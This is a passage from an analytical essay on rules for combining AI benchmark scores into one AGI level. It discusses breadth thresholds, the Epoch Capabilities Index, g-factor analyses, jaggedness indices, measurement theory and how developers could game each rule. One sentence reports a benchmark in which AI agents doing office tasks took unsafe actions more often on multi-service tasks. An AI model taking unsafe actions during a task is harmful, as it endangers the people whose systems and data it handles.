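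Neither scheme gives an exact value for the setting it keeps fixed. If successful operation means a score of 50, GPT-5 succeeds in five of ten domains, which is short of a majority, and would be G.3. If it means a score of 40, GPT-5 succeeds in eight and would be G.4. The grades are also coarse. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher for autonomy, effect on its surroundings and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Reporting the share of domains in which a system succeeds would show progress between the grades.

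### Tasks that a system must pass

Under a breadth threshold, all failures count equally, but some seem to matter more than others. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues leave open whether a system should always have to pass certain tasks. Their main candidates are what they call metacognitive tasks: learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people think and know. They describe such abilities as "key prerequisites" for generality, which suggests a system without them should not qualify, however many other tasks it passes.

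The result would combine a breadth threshold with a minimum rule. To earn a level, a system would have to reach the level's standard on at least a share q of all tasks and a set standard on every task in a short must-pass list. The retention test that Reynolds wants to add to a weighted average works the same way.

Learning new skills most deserves a place on the short list. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues argue that developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use. If a system fails 10% of tasks but can learn each of those in a day, its failures are temporary, whereas a system that cannot learn will fall further behind as new kinds of work appear. Knowing when to ask for help is valuable because a count of passes does not measure how badly a system fails, and a system that recognises its limits can hand a task over before it does much damage.

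The wording of a must-pass task can determine whether a system qualifies. If learning a skill requires retaining it in a later session, GPT-5 would fail at every breadth threshold in the grid because it scored zero for memory storage. If learning the skill within one conversation is enough, GPT-5 might pass. The people who write the short list of must-pass tasks therefore have more influence over the result than those who choose the other tasks.

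A must-pass list also brings back the minimum rule's sensitivity to bad luck. The system at the 55th percentile in the earlier example has a 99% chance of scoring above the median in at least six of ten domains. If it must also score above the median in three particular domains, its chance drops to 59%. Testers could recover much of the loss by testing those three domains more thoroughly. This takes far less work than testing every task more thoroughly, but only if the list is short.

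## One estimated ability, with unevenness reported beside it

The rules so far combine the scores with a formula. Item response theory, a statistical method, instead assumes that each system has one underlying ability and each test has a difficulty, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of results. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exam papers. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that the method assumes the trait behind the answers lies on a continuum that nobody can observe directly, and aims to find each person's position on it.

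The main example for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope, which sets how fast the expected score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both tests have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

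| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A test tends to have a steep slope if its questions are all about equally hard, because a model gets most of them wrong until its ability reaches that level and most of them right soon after. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such a test is very sensitive within a narrow range of ability, while a test with questions of mixed difficulty covers a wide range but has few questions at each level.

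The main advantage of this method is that it separates a model's ability from a test's difficulty. In results that Epoch AI lists, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems. A model with one level of mathematical ability should score much lower on a much harder test, so the gap need not show any unevenness. A geometric or harmonic mean would still penalise the 19% as a weakness.

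### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 41 tests according to its *Overview*. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because Epoch uses the models that have taken several to work out the tests' relative difficulty. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability. For each model, Epoch estimates a range of plausible abilities, which it reports as a mean and a 90% interval.

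The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. These are some of the scores that Epoch AI lists for models released up to the summer of 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 | 151–155 |
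| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159–166 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161 | 159–164 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |

The intervals for the last three models overlap almost completely, so their order means very little. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October the top scores had risen to 169 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 168 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since taken the lead. A model's score can also change after release. GPT-6 Astra had 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 when Lee compared them in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch refits the whole table as new results come in, which can shift a model's score slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

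Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch wants more long-running benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

Epoch treats the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that the size of each step depends on the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, and that the underlying trait is only a tendency to score well on benchmarks. This seems right, because stretching the top of the scale and changing the shape of the curves to match would fit the data equally well and keep the models in the same order, but would change the yearly rate of progress.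 The index is therefore better evidence of how models rank than of how much AI has improved.

### Where the unevenness goes

Suppose a model scores 72% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. Its ARC-AGI score alone gives an estimated ability of 150, and its WeirdML score alone gives 140. If the two tests are equally noisy, fitting them together gives about 148.5, which is closer to 150 because ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 148.5 should score about 66% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML, so this one scored 6 points higher than expected on ARC-AGI and 17 points lower on WeirdML. The formula has no term for a model's particular strengths or weaknesses, so it treats both differences as noise. A model that scored exactly as expected on both tests would also get 148.5.

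The estimate therefore behaves much like an average, with strengths offsetting weaknesses, except that the weights come from the data. A test's influence on the estimate is roughly proportional to its slope divided by the square of its noise. If an ability varies independently of the others, a test of it will have a shallow slope and a lot of noise, so it will hardly count. This is a sensible way to find what the tests have in common, but it gives the least weight to the weaknesses that a minimum rule is meant to catch.

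A model's unevenness mostly doesn't widen its interval, because Epoch estimates the noise separately for each test but not for each model. The width depends mainly on how many tests the model has taken and how informative they are at its level. *AI Measurement Science* recommends methods like this one partly because average accuracy gives little information about where a model fails, but a single ability score gives no more.

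A weakness that all models share is even harder to find. Suppose every AI model does badly on a memory test that any adult would pass. The fit uses only AI results, so it will rate the test as very difficult, and the formula will then predict each model's low score correctly. Jaggedness, in the sense of a departure from the human pattern, can therefore go unnoticed because it doesn't even produce a prediction error.

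Epoch partly remedies this with separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from the tests in that domain alone. When GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166, Lee gave it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on software, with 167. A mathematics score of 170 means the model did as well on mathematics tests as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

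These gaps show how a model differs from other models, not from people. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets every domain scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5 therefore gets the same score in mathematics and software, whatever its real strengths. For the same reason, the scores cannot show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at other things over the long run.

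### Is there one ability to estimate?

The formula assigns each model a single ability whether or not such a thing exists. Psychologists have debated the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, g, to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A common check is to compute the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In human tests, it typically accounts for 40% to 60% of that variation.

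*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this check to AI, using the published scores of 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than it does in people.

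Some of this is due to the passage of time. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so their scores would rise together even if the abilities were unrelated, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together as children grow. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77%.

An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer summarises, found a figure of about 66% across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They also found a strong common factor, but they think it reflects achievement more than intelligence and resembles the knowledge people acquire. They found little evidence of an ability to solve new kinds of problem.

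The "rise and fall" in Krakauer's title comes from comparing periods on the same five benchmarks:

| Models | Number | Variation explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| All | 19 | 90% |

Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to developers starting to specialise, for example in programming or step-by-step reasoning. That may be right, but the figure would also fall if the later models were closer together in general ability, without being any more specialised. Suppose that any two of the five tests correlate at 0.9, so that the first component accounts for 92% of the variation. If a later group of models is only half as spread out in general ability, but its members' particular strengths and weaknesses are as large as before, the correlation drops to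 0.69 and the first component's share to 75%. Seven models in each period are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

The evidence for the period after September 2024 is weaker still. Krakauer reports 64% for the first component on four benchmarks, but only four models had all the scores. To see what chance alone could produce, he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, which breaks any real connection between the tests. The first component still reached about 64% on the same four benchmarks in one shuffle out of 20, and chance could produce an even higher figure with only four models. He accepts that his evidence for a second factor in this period is only suggestive, and no second factor passed his test in any of the periods he could check.

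He also argues that the models trade one skill for another, because after subtracting the first component he finds mostly negative correlations between the five tests, averaging −0.24. But the subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. All five tests have nearly equal weight in the component, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests, that forces the average correlation to be about −0.25. The correlations between particular tests may still mean something, since competition mathematics and advanced science stay positively correlated with each other, as do arithmetic and programming.

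On balance, there is good evidence that these five tests share one strong factor, and little evidence that it is weakening. But the tests are all in text, and they cover knowledge, mathematics, science and code. None measures hearing or memory from one session to the next, so the results don't show that those abilities would also correlate with the factor.

### Ranking models is not the same as showing generality

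Krakauer argues that in psychology "general intelligence" describes how abilities correlate, not how many there are. People who say a model is approaching AGI usually mean that it has many abilities, and a common factor is poor evidence of that.

He places each of the 19 models on a scale from 0, for the weakest, to 100, for the strongest. GPT-4 gets 58, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024, gets 100. That score means o1-preview is the best of the 19 on whatever the tests measure in common, not that it is fully general. Adding a stronger model to the sample would push o1-preview below 100.

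Correlations also don't reflect how high the scores are. Scores on a memory test could range from 0% for the worst model to 4% for the best, spaced exactly according to the models' overall ability. The test would correlate perfectly with the common factor, and adding it to the set would make the factor look stronger, even though none of the models can remember anything useful.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports similar unevenness on 11 real tasks from Epoch's own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design. GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on the ECI in October, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65% of the marks. The leading models were best at well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and weaker at designing informative experiments and interpreting the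 results.

### A second number for unevenness

If one number hides unevenness, an obvious solution is to publish a second number that measures it. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to separate breadth from narrow capability, which José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published in 2021. They start with a curve ψ(h), the share of tasks at difficulty h that a system gets right, and calculate two quantities from it:

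capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability²)

Capability is the area under the curve of success rate against task difficulty, and generality is high when that curve falls steeply. By this definition, a perfectly general system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails all harder ones. For example, one system might succeed at every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it, while another succeeds at half the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10 and none above that. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has infinite generality and the second has a generality of 0.2.

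Unlike a common factor, which only exists for a group, this measure applies to a single system. It needs a scale of difficulty, and the result depends heavily on which scale is used. If the scale reflects how hard tasks are for people, a system that proves hard theorems but cannot reliably count steaming mugs will have low generality. If the scale is based on AI results, as in the ECI, counting the mugs may rank as a hard task, and the same system will look more general.

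The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose avoids this problem by comparing each score with human results directly. It is the standard deviation of a system's z-scores, or distances from the human average:

J = √( [(z₁ − z̄)² + … + (zₙ − z̄)²] / n )

Here z̄ is the mean of the n z-scores, after any capping. A system with the same z-score on every task has a J of 0. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. The table shows J for the two Gemini models. Its percentiles and levels are illustrative, and are calculated by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve and using the 50th and 90th percentile cut-offs from Levels of AGI.

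| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mean | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Level by the mean | 69th percentile, Competent | 92nd percentile, Expert |
| Level by the minimum | 15th percentile, below Competent | 68th percentile, Competent |

The choice of rule changes each model's level by one, and Gemini 3 Pro gets the same level under the minimum as Gemini 2.5 Pro gets under the mean. The two tasks have different human baselines and only illustrate the method, and Morris and colleagues don't endorse these benchmarks. Neither model has an official level on this basis.

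These percentiles also treat a combined score as if it came from one test. It would be fairer to compare a model's mean with people's means, and its minimum with people's minimums. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5 in people, this comparison raises Gemini 2.5 Pro to about the 71st percentile by the mean and the 25th by the minimum, and Gemini 3 Pro to the 94th and 83rd, but all four levels stay the same.

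The same assumption helps to interpret the index, which has no natural threshold for "very jagged". A typical person would have a J of about 0.4 on two such tests. About 1 person in 400 would have a gap as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about 1 in 15 would have one as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's. By this rough measure, Gemini 3 Pro is uneven, but not extremely so.

With two tasks, the mean minus J is exactly the lower score, so a reader who has both numbers has lost almost nothing. This doesn't work with ten tasks, where a system with a mean of 1 and a J of 0.9 could have a lowest score anywhere from −1.7, far below the human average, to 0.7, well above it. J also doesn't show whether the unevenness comes from unusually high or unusually low scores. A system that matches the human average on nine tasks has a J of 0.9 whether it is three standard deviations above average on the tenth, which is a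 remarkable talent, or three below, which is a severe disability.

Capping also makes changes in J a less reliable way to track whether models are becoming smoother, which is how Morris and colleagues use them. Suppose a model scores at the cap of 3 in mathematics and −1 in memory, and its successor is still at the cap in mathematics but scores 0 in memory. J falls from 2 to 1.5. If the successor's mathematics has also improved greatly, the real gap may have widened, but the calculation leaves out everything above the cap.

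A second number is still useful because it indicates that the scores behind a mean may be uneven, which the ECI's interval does not do. A reader who needs to know about a particular weakness would find the lowest score and its domain more useful.

### Keeping the profile

The alternative is to publish only the profile, without an overall level. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do this with their ten faculties. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does it with the AI Capability Indicators it launched in June 2025. These are nine scales, including language, social interaction, creativity, vision and the manipulation of objects. Each scale has five levels, with the most demanding human abilities at level 5. At the launch, the OECD put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

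Reporting the nine levels separately avoids the need for a rule to combine the scales, but each scale still needs a rule to combine the abilities within it. Knowledge, learning and memory share a single scale, for example. GPT-5 scored 90 for knowledge and 0 for memory storage on the AGI Score, and a tester who had to give it one level for both would have to choose between an average, a minimum and something in between. Readers are less likely to notice these nine choices because each scale has only one name.

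Regulators and forecasters do need one answer, as critics of schemes like the OECD's usually point out, but many decisions don't require a level of general intelligence. A government worried about hacking can set its threshold on a cybersecurity score and ignore the rest of the profile. Epoch added 34 tests to build such a score, and Mantell and Stewart report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both reached 171 on it in October.

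The reply is harder to answer when the decision refers to AGI itself, as some forecasts and obligations do. Somebody then has to turn the profile into a yes or a no. If the profile's publisher has not named a rule for doing this, each reader will use their own. Two people can then look at the same nine levels and disagree about whether AGI has arrived, without noticing that they disagree only about the rule.

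## What could justify one rule over another

People can justify one rule over another by what the scores mean, how abilities combine in real work, or what the level is for. The meaning of the scores can rule out a formula, but it rarely rules out all but one. Evidence about how abilities combine could identify the right rule for one kind of task, and the level's purpose can identify the right rule for one kind of decision.

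### What the scale allows

The results of some calculations depend on an arbitrary choice of units. A day at 80°F seems twice as hot as one at 40°F, but in Celsius the temperatures are about 27° and 4°. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers*, use this example to explain that a statement about measurements is meaningful when no permissible change of scale changes whether it is true. Converting kilograms to pounds changes only the unit, while converting Fahrenheit to Celsius also moves the zero. A ranking, such as the hardness of minerals, fixes only the order, so any rescaling that keeps the order is permissible. Comparing two medians on such a scale is meaningful, but comparing two means is not.

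Human percentiles are close to a ranking of this kind. If human ability follows a bell curve, the step from the 50th to the 60th percentile is 0.25 standard deviations, while the step from the 89th to the 99th is 1.10. The two scales can disagree about which of two systems is better on average, as this illustration shows:

| | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles in three domains | 99, 60, 40 | 80, 70, 60 | |
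| The same results as standard scores | 2.33, 0.25, −0.25 | 0.84, 0.52, 0.25 | |
| Mean percentile | 66 | 70 | B |
| Mean standard score | 0.78 | 0.54 | A |
| Median percentile | 60 | 70 | B |
| Lowest percentile | 40 | 60 | B |
| Domains above the median person | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B |

Converting percentiles to standard scores stretches the top of the scale, where A has its one exceptional result, which reverses the order of the means. B is ahead on the median, the minimum and the count of domains on either scale, and no other stretching applied to all three domains could change that.

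One sound interpretation of the mean percentile is the chance that a system outperforms a randomly chosen person in a randomly chosen domain, which is 66% for A and 70% for B. Averaging percentiles is fine for measuring that chance. But if the average is meant to represent an amount of ability, ten percentile points must represent the same amount in every domain and at every point on the scale.

Standard scores treat one standard deviation of memory as equal to one of mathematics, but this is only a convention. If people differ very little in some ability, a small improvement in it raises a system's score by many standard deviations. The AGI Score also relies on a convention, because its induction test gives one extra point for reaching the median and one for reaching the 90th percentile.

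Economists worked out the consequences of such limits while studying how to combine many people's well-being into one judgment about society. In 1970 Amartya Sen recast the problem so that the answer depends on how far one person's well-being can be compared with another's, as Roberts (2006) recounts in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. The mathematics is the same if domains take the place of people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, survey the main results, which look like this for domain scores:

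| What a tester can compare across domains | Rules that the theorems support |
|---|---|
| nothing | one chosen domain decides everything |
| which of two scores is higher | the score at one fixed position, such as the lowest, the median or the highest |
| also the size of differences | the sum or average |
| also ratios, measured from a true zero | generalised means |

Each row adds information, so the rules in the rows above it remain available. The result for rankings also assumes that the rule treats all domains alike, that a gain in every domain raises the level, and that tiny changes in the scores never cause a sudden jump in the level. This result covers breadth thresholds as well as the minimum. The results for averages and generalised means also require that a gain in just one domain raises the level.

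A rule that gives up the condition about jumps can respond to single domains and still need only a ranking. Leximin compares two systems' lowest scores, then their second-lowest if the lowest are tied, and so on. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest score of 0, so the plain minimum rule ties them. Leximin puts GPT-5 ahead because its second-lowest score is 30 and GPT-4's is 0. But leximin ranks systems without producing a number, so it would not give any system a level.

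Raw test results are often worse than percentiles because their units are unrelated. Ebert and Welsch studied this problem for pollution in *Meaningful environmental indices* (2004), and Welsch gives an example from the Netherlands in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average fell from 258 to 255. But if phosphorus is converted to its nitrogen equivalent, which multiplies it by ten, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls either way, because multiplying one component by ten multiplies both years' geometric means by the same factor.

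This favours the geometric mean for quantities with a true zero but no common unit, such as reading speed and typing speed. Exam marks usually lack a true zero, since scoring zero in an exam rarely means a complete lack of ability. If the unit and the zero of every test are arbitrary, the only meaningful index is one that depends on a single test.

Without a common scale, a tester can still report the comparisons on which every reasonable scale would agree. In an example from Sen that Roberts quotes, nobody needs an exact measure of well-being to judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. Similarly, a tester might be sure that going from no lasting memory to an ordinary one matters more than going from the 98th to the 99th percentile in mathematics. GPT-5 would rank above GPT-4 because it matches or beats GPT-4 in every domain, but the tester might be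 unable to rank systems A and B. A single level ranks or ties every pair of systems, whether or not the scores justify it.

### Arrow's theorem and rankings of models

Arrow's impossibility theorem is the best-known result about combining judgments, and it is easy to apply too widely. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat tasks as voters and models as candidates. The theorem applies to what they call ordinal benchmarks, which use only the order of the models on each task. No such benchmark with at least three tasks and three models can meet all of these conditions:

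- It accepts every possible set of rankings.
- A model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall.
- No single task dictates the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

In one example, three models compete on nine tasks and earn a win each time they beat another model on a task. The first two tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model joins, the second model has 19 wins and the first has 16, although the order of the original three is unchanged on every task.

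Arrow's theorem does not cover cardinal benchmarks, which average numerical scores, so Zhang and Hardt's evidence about them is empirical. They studied seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, measuring how much the ranking of models differed between tasks and how much supposedly irrelevant changes could alter the overall ranking. One such change is to give some questions random answers, which narrows the gaps between models' scores on a task without changing their relative performance. The more the rankings differed between tasks, the more these changes could alter the overall ranking. This pattern is strong in existing benchmarks, but it does not prove that nobody could design a better one.

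Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found similar problems in results for 23 language models on 57 subjects. In formal logic, they compared three models on accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote produced a cycle with no winner. They found such cycles in 51 of the subjects. One condition that rules out cycles is that the models can be arranged in a line so that, on each measure, they rank progressively lower in both directions from the best model. All 57 subjects met this condition in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined.

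A level based on human percentiles avoids Arrow's theorem. A percentile compares a system with people, so it does not change when a new model comes out, and it lets a tester conclude that a system's mathematics is better than its memory. Arrow's framework excludes such comparisons between abilities. The theorem is a good reason to distrust leaderboards built only from rankings, but it doesn't show that a single AGI level is impossible.

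### How abilities combine in real work

A rule could also be justified as a model of what happens when a system uses its abilities together. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a well-known model of this kind in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The finished product has value only if every step of the work succeeds, so the chance of success is the chances at each step multiplied together. For five independent steps that are each 90% reliable, it is

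0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. A system with four perfect steps and one that works half the time has the same average reliability, but it succeeds only 50% of the time.

If a task succeeds only when five independent steps all succeed, its chance of success is the product of their reliabilities. This supports the geometric mean over the minimum, because the geometric mean is the fifth root of that product and so ranks systems in the same order as their chances of success. If each step is 90% reliable, raising one to 100% raises the overall chance from 59% to 66%, while the minimum stays at 90%. But the argument depends on knowing the reliability of each step in a real task, which exam scores don't provide. A score of 40 for vision does not mean that a system fails at 60% of the steps that involve sight.

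Real work also allows second tries. If the system notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step becomes 99% reliable and the whole task 95% reliable. This gain depends on the system noticing its own failures. In Mollick's poetry course, Claude Fable 5.2 fixed each fault within minutes, but only after he had pointed it out.

Economists have a more flexible formula for cases in which they don't want to assume how far one input can replace another. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution function has the same form as the generalised mean, with inputs such as labour and machinery in place of domain scores. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of another:

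σ = 1 / (1 − p)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is infinite for the ordinary mean, 1 for the geometric mean, ½ for the harmonic mean and 0 for the minimum. Economists estimate σ from data, for example from how firms change their mix of inputs when prices change. So for a given kind of work, researchers could try to measure p, the exponent that determines which mean is used, instead of choosing it by taste.

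Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* does not estimate how far one ability can make up for another. It argues by analogy with engineering, where one weak component can limit a whole system, and with psychology, where poor working memory can hold back reasoning. It also cites the tendency for people who are strong in one ability to be strong in others. That is weak support, because two abilities can be correlated and still make up for each other. For example, tall people tend to have long arms, but extra height can make up for shorter arms when reaching a high shelf.

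Some results from AI agents fit the bottleneck argument but don't directly test it. *ClawsBench* (2026) gives agents office work in simulated software. Across 33 test conditions, their success rate was 23 percentage points lower on tasks that involved several services than on tasks within one, and their rate of unsafe actions was about 10 points higher. If a task needed two independent successes instead of one, each with a 64% chance, the success rate would fall from 64% to about 41%, which matches the 23-point drop. But tasks across several services may also be longer, or harder for other reasons.

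There is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage but earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Plenty of work doesn't need the missing ability, and when it does, developers can often supply a substitute, such as a search tool or a codebase pasted into the context window. GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness, which suggests how much the software around a model can matter, though better note-keeping may explain only part of the gain.

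Such substitutes probably work less well as tasks get longer, so there may be no single p even for memory. Instead, p would be high for short tasks and lower for long ones.

Testers could measure compensation directly by restricting one model's memory aids and reasoning to several levels each, then recording how often it completed whole tasks under each combination. The table illustrates what they would see if memory improved from 50 to 90, with both abilities expressed as percentages.

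| How the abilities combine | Gain when reasoning is at 50 | Gain when reasoning is at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 points | 20 points |
| O-ring product | 20 points | 36 points |
| Minimum | 0 points | 40 points |

If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, better memory improves performance by the same amount however well a system reasons, but if one ability is a bottleneck for the other, better memory helps more when the system reasons well. Testers would have to choose the measure of success beforehand, because under the O-ring rule, which multiplies abilities together, the gains for strong and weak reasoners would be equal on a logarithmic scale.

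No published study seems to have estimated p for a real AI system in this way. Reynolds's proposal to compare systems with and without their aids would vary only one ability, and Prunty and colleagues compared their rules on simulated systems. Claims that general intelligence works like an O-ring, or like an average, are therefore guesses for now.

### What the level is for

If p differs from one kind of work to another, the choice of rule has to depend partly on the decision being made. Roberts and colleagues make a similar point about index numbers, that a statement can be meaningful and still be of no use to the person who has to act on it.

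A system's effect on employment depends on how many whole jobs it can cover. The natural rule sets a minimum level for each ability a job requires, then counts the jobs for which the system meets every minimum. A weakness in an ability the job doesn't use should not count. Morris and colleagues expect that systems could replace workers in some sectors before reaching the Expert level overall, as long as their weakest abilities are good enough, perhaps Competent, and their strongest abilities match the work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the AGI Score, by contrast, measures "human-level" and not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation.

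If general intelligence means parity with a person, that suggests requiring a minimum level in every ability, since people expect a colleague to cope with most ordinary requests, whatever they involve. But the minimum should be about the level of people's own weakest abilities, which is far below the median.

Danger may depend on the highest score. AI companies' safety frameworks look for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or hacking, as Morris and colleagues describe. One of these can be enough to require stronger safeguards, however weak the system is elsewhere. This is a maximum rule:

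L = max(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Using the highest score as the overall level, which is the limit of the generalised mean as p approaches infinity, makes sense only for a list of dangerous abilities. GPT-5's highest score across the ten domains is 100, in mathematics and in reading and writing, which is not useful to a safety team.

Most serious harms need several abilities at once, so a better rule would rate a system on each kind of harm by its lowest score among the abilities that harm requires, then take the highest of these ratings as its overall level. Suppose a biological attack needs biology, where a system scores 90, and practical planning, where it scores 40. A cyberattack needs programming, at 85, and knowledge of networks, at 80. The system gets 40 for the biological attack and 80 for the cyberattack, so its overall level is 80. But a capable person using the system can do the planning,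 which raises the rating for the biological attack to 90. The rule therefore depends on whether the concern is people misusing a system or a system acting by itself.

Morris and colleagues also describe risks that fit none of these rules. A system with superhuman skill in one area and little common sense might cause accidents that a more even system would avoid. But a very uneven system may need people to fill its gaps, which makes a loss of control less likely. Improving a weak ability could therefore reduce one risk and increase another, whereas an average, minimum or maximum never falls when an ability improves.

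One objection is that if the level changes with the question, it measures suitability for a purpose, not general intelligence. Under the maximum rule, a system that was brilliant at hacking and useless at everything else could get the top level, and it would be absurd to call such a system general.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests a reply by treating AGI as a concept for people to design. It follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who proposed replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones that suit a task. On this view, asking what AGI really means is less useful than asking what the concept is needed for, and there may be no right weights or right p independent of a purpose. I think this is right up to a point, but a useful rule need not measure generality.

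A sensible compromise is to use the word "general" only for rules under which no single ability is enough for a high level. That allows the minimum, a demanding breadth threshold or an average over many domains, but not the maximum. A threshold for danger can be called a danger threshold instead.

Somebody also has to choose the purpose. The same paper recommends that the public ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. Whoever sets the definition controls when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, which can affect the company's valuation, contracts and legal duties. An author with a stake in the definition can still write a good one, but a regulator should be wary of borrowing a definition from a company it regulates.

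### How developers could game each rule

A developer has a reason to raise its system's level if it wants to attract customers, and to lower it if it wants to avoid regulation. The table shows one way to manipulate the level in each direction, for systems that start with the same score in all ten domains.

| Rule | All at 40, then one domain trained to 100 | All at 80, then hearing switched off |
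|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 → 46 | 80 → 72 |
| Geometric mean | 40 → 44 | 80 → 0 |
| Minimum | 40 → 40 | 80 → 0 |
| Sixth-highest score | 40 → 40 | 80 → 80 |
| Maximum | 40 → 100 | 80 → 80 |

The minimum rule resists this kind of inflation but would be a poor trigger for regulation. A developer could release a system without hearing, stay at level zero, and sell hearing as a separate product. To prevent this, a law based on the minimum would have to cover any combination of products that a customer could easily put together.

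Using the minimum also gives developers a reason to make narrow repairs. Gordienko and colleagues cite a warning that a focus on failures encourages developers to move the errors elsewhere, which creates only the appearance of progress. A developer could train a system on the style of question that testers use for its weakest domain, and let every stronger domain fall to the same score without lowering the overall score. Under the geometric mean, replacing a zero with a token ability can be enough to raise the overall score.

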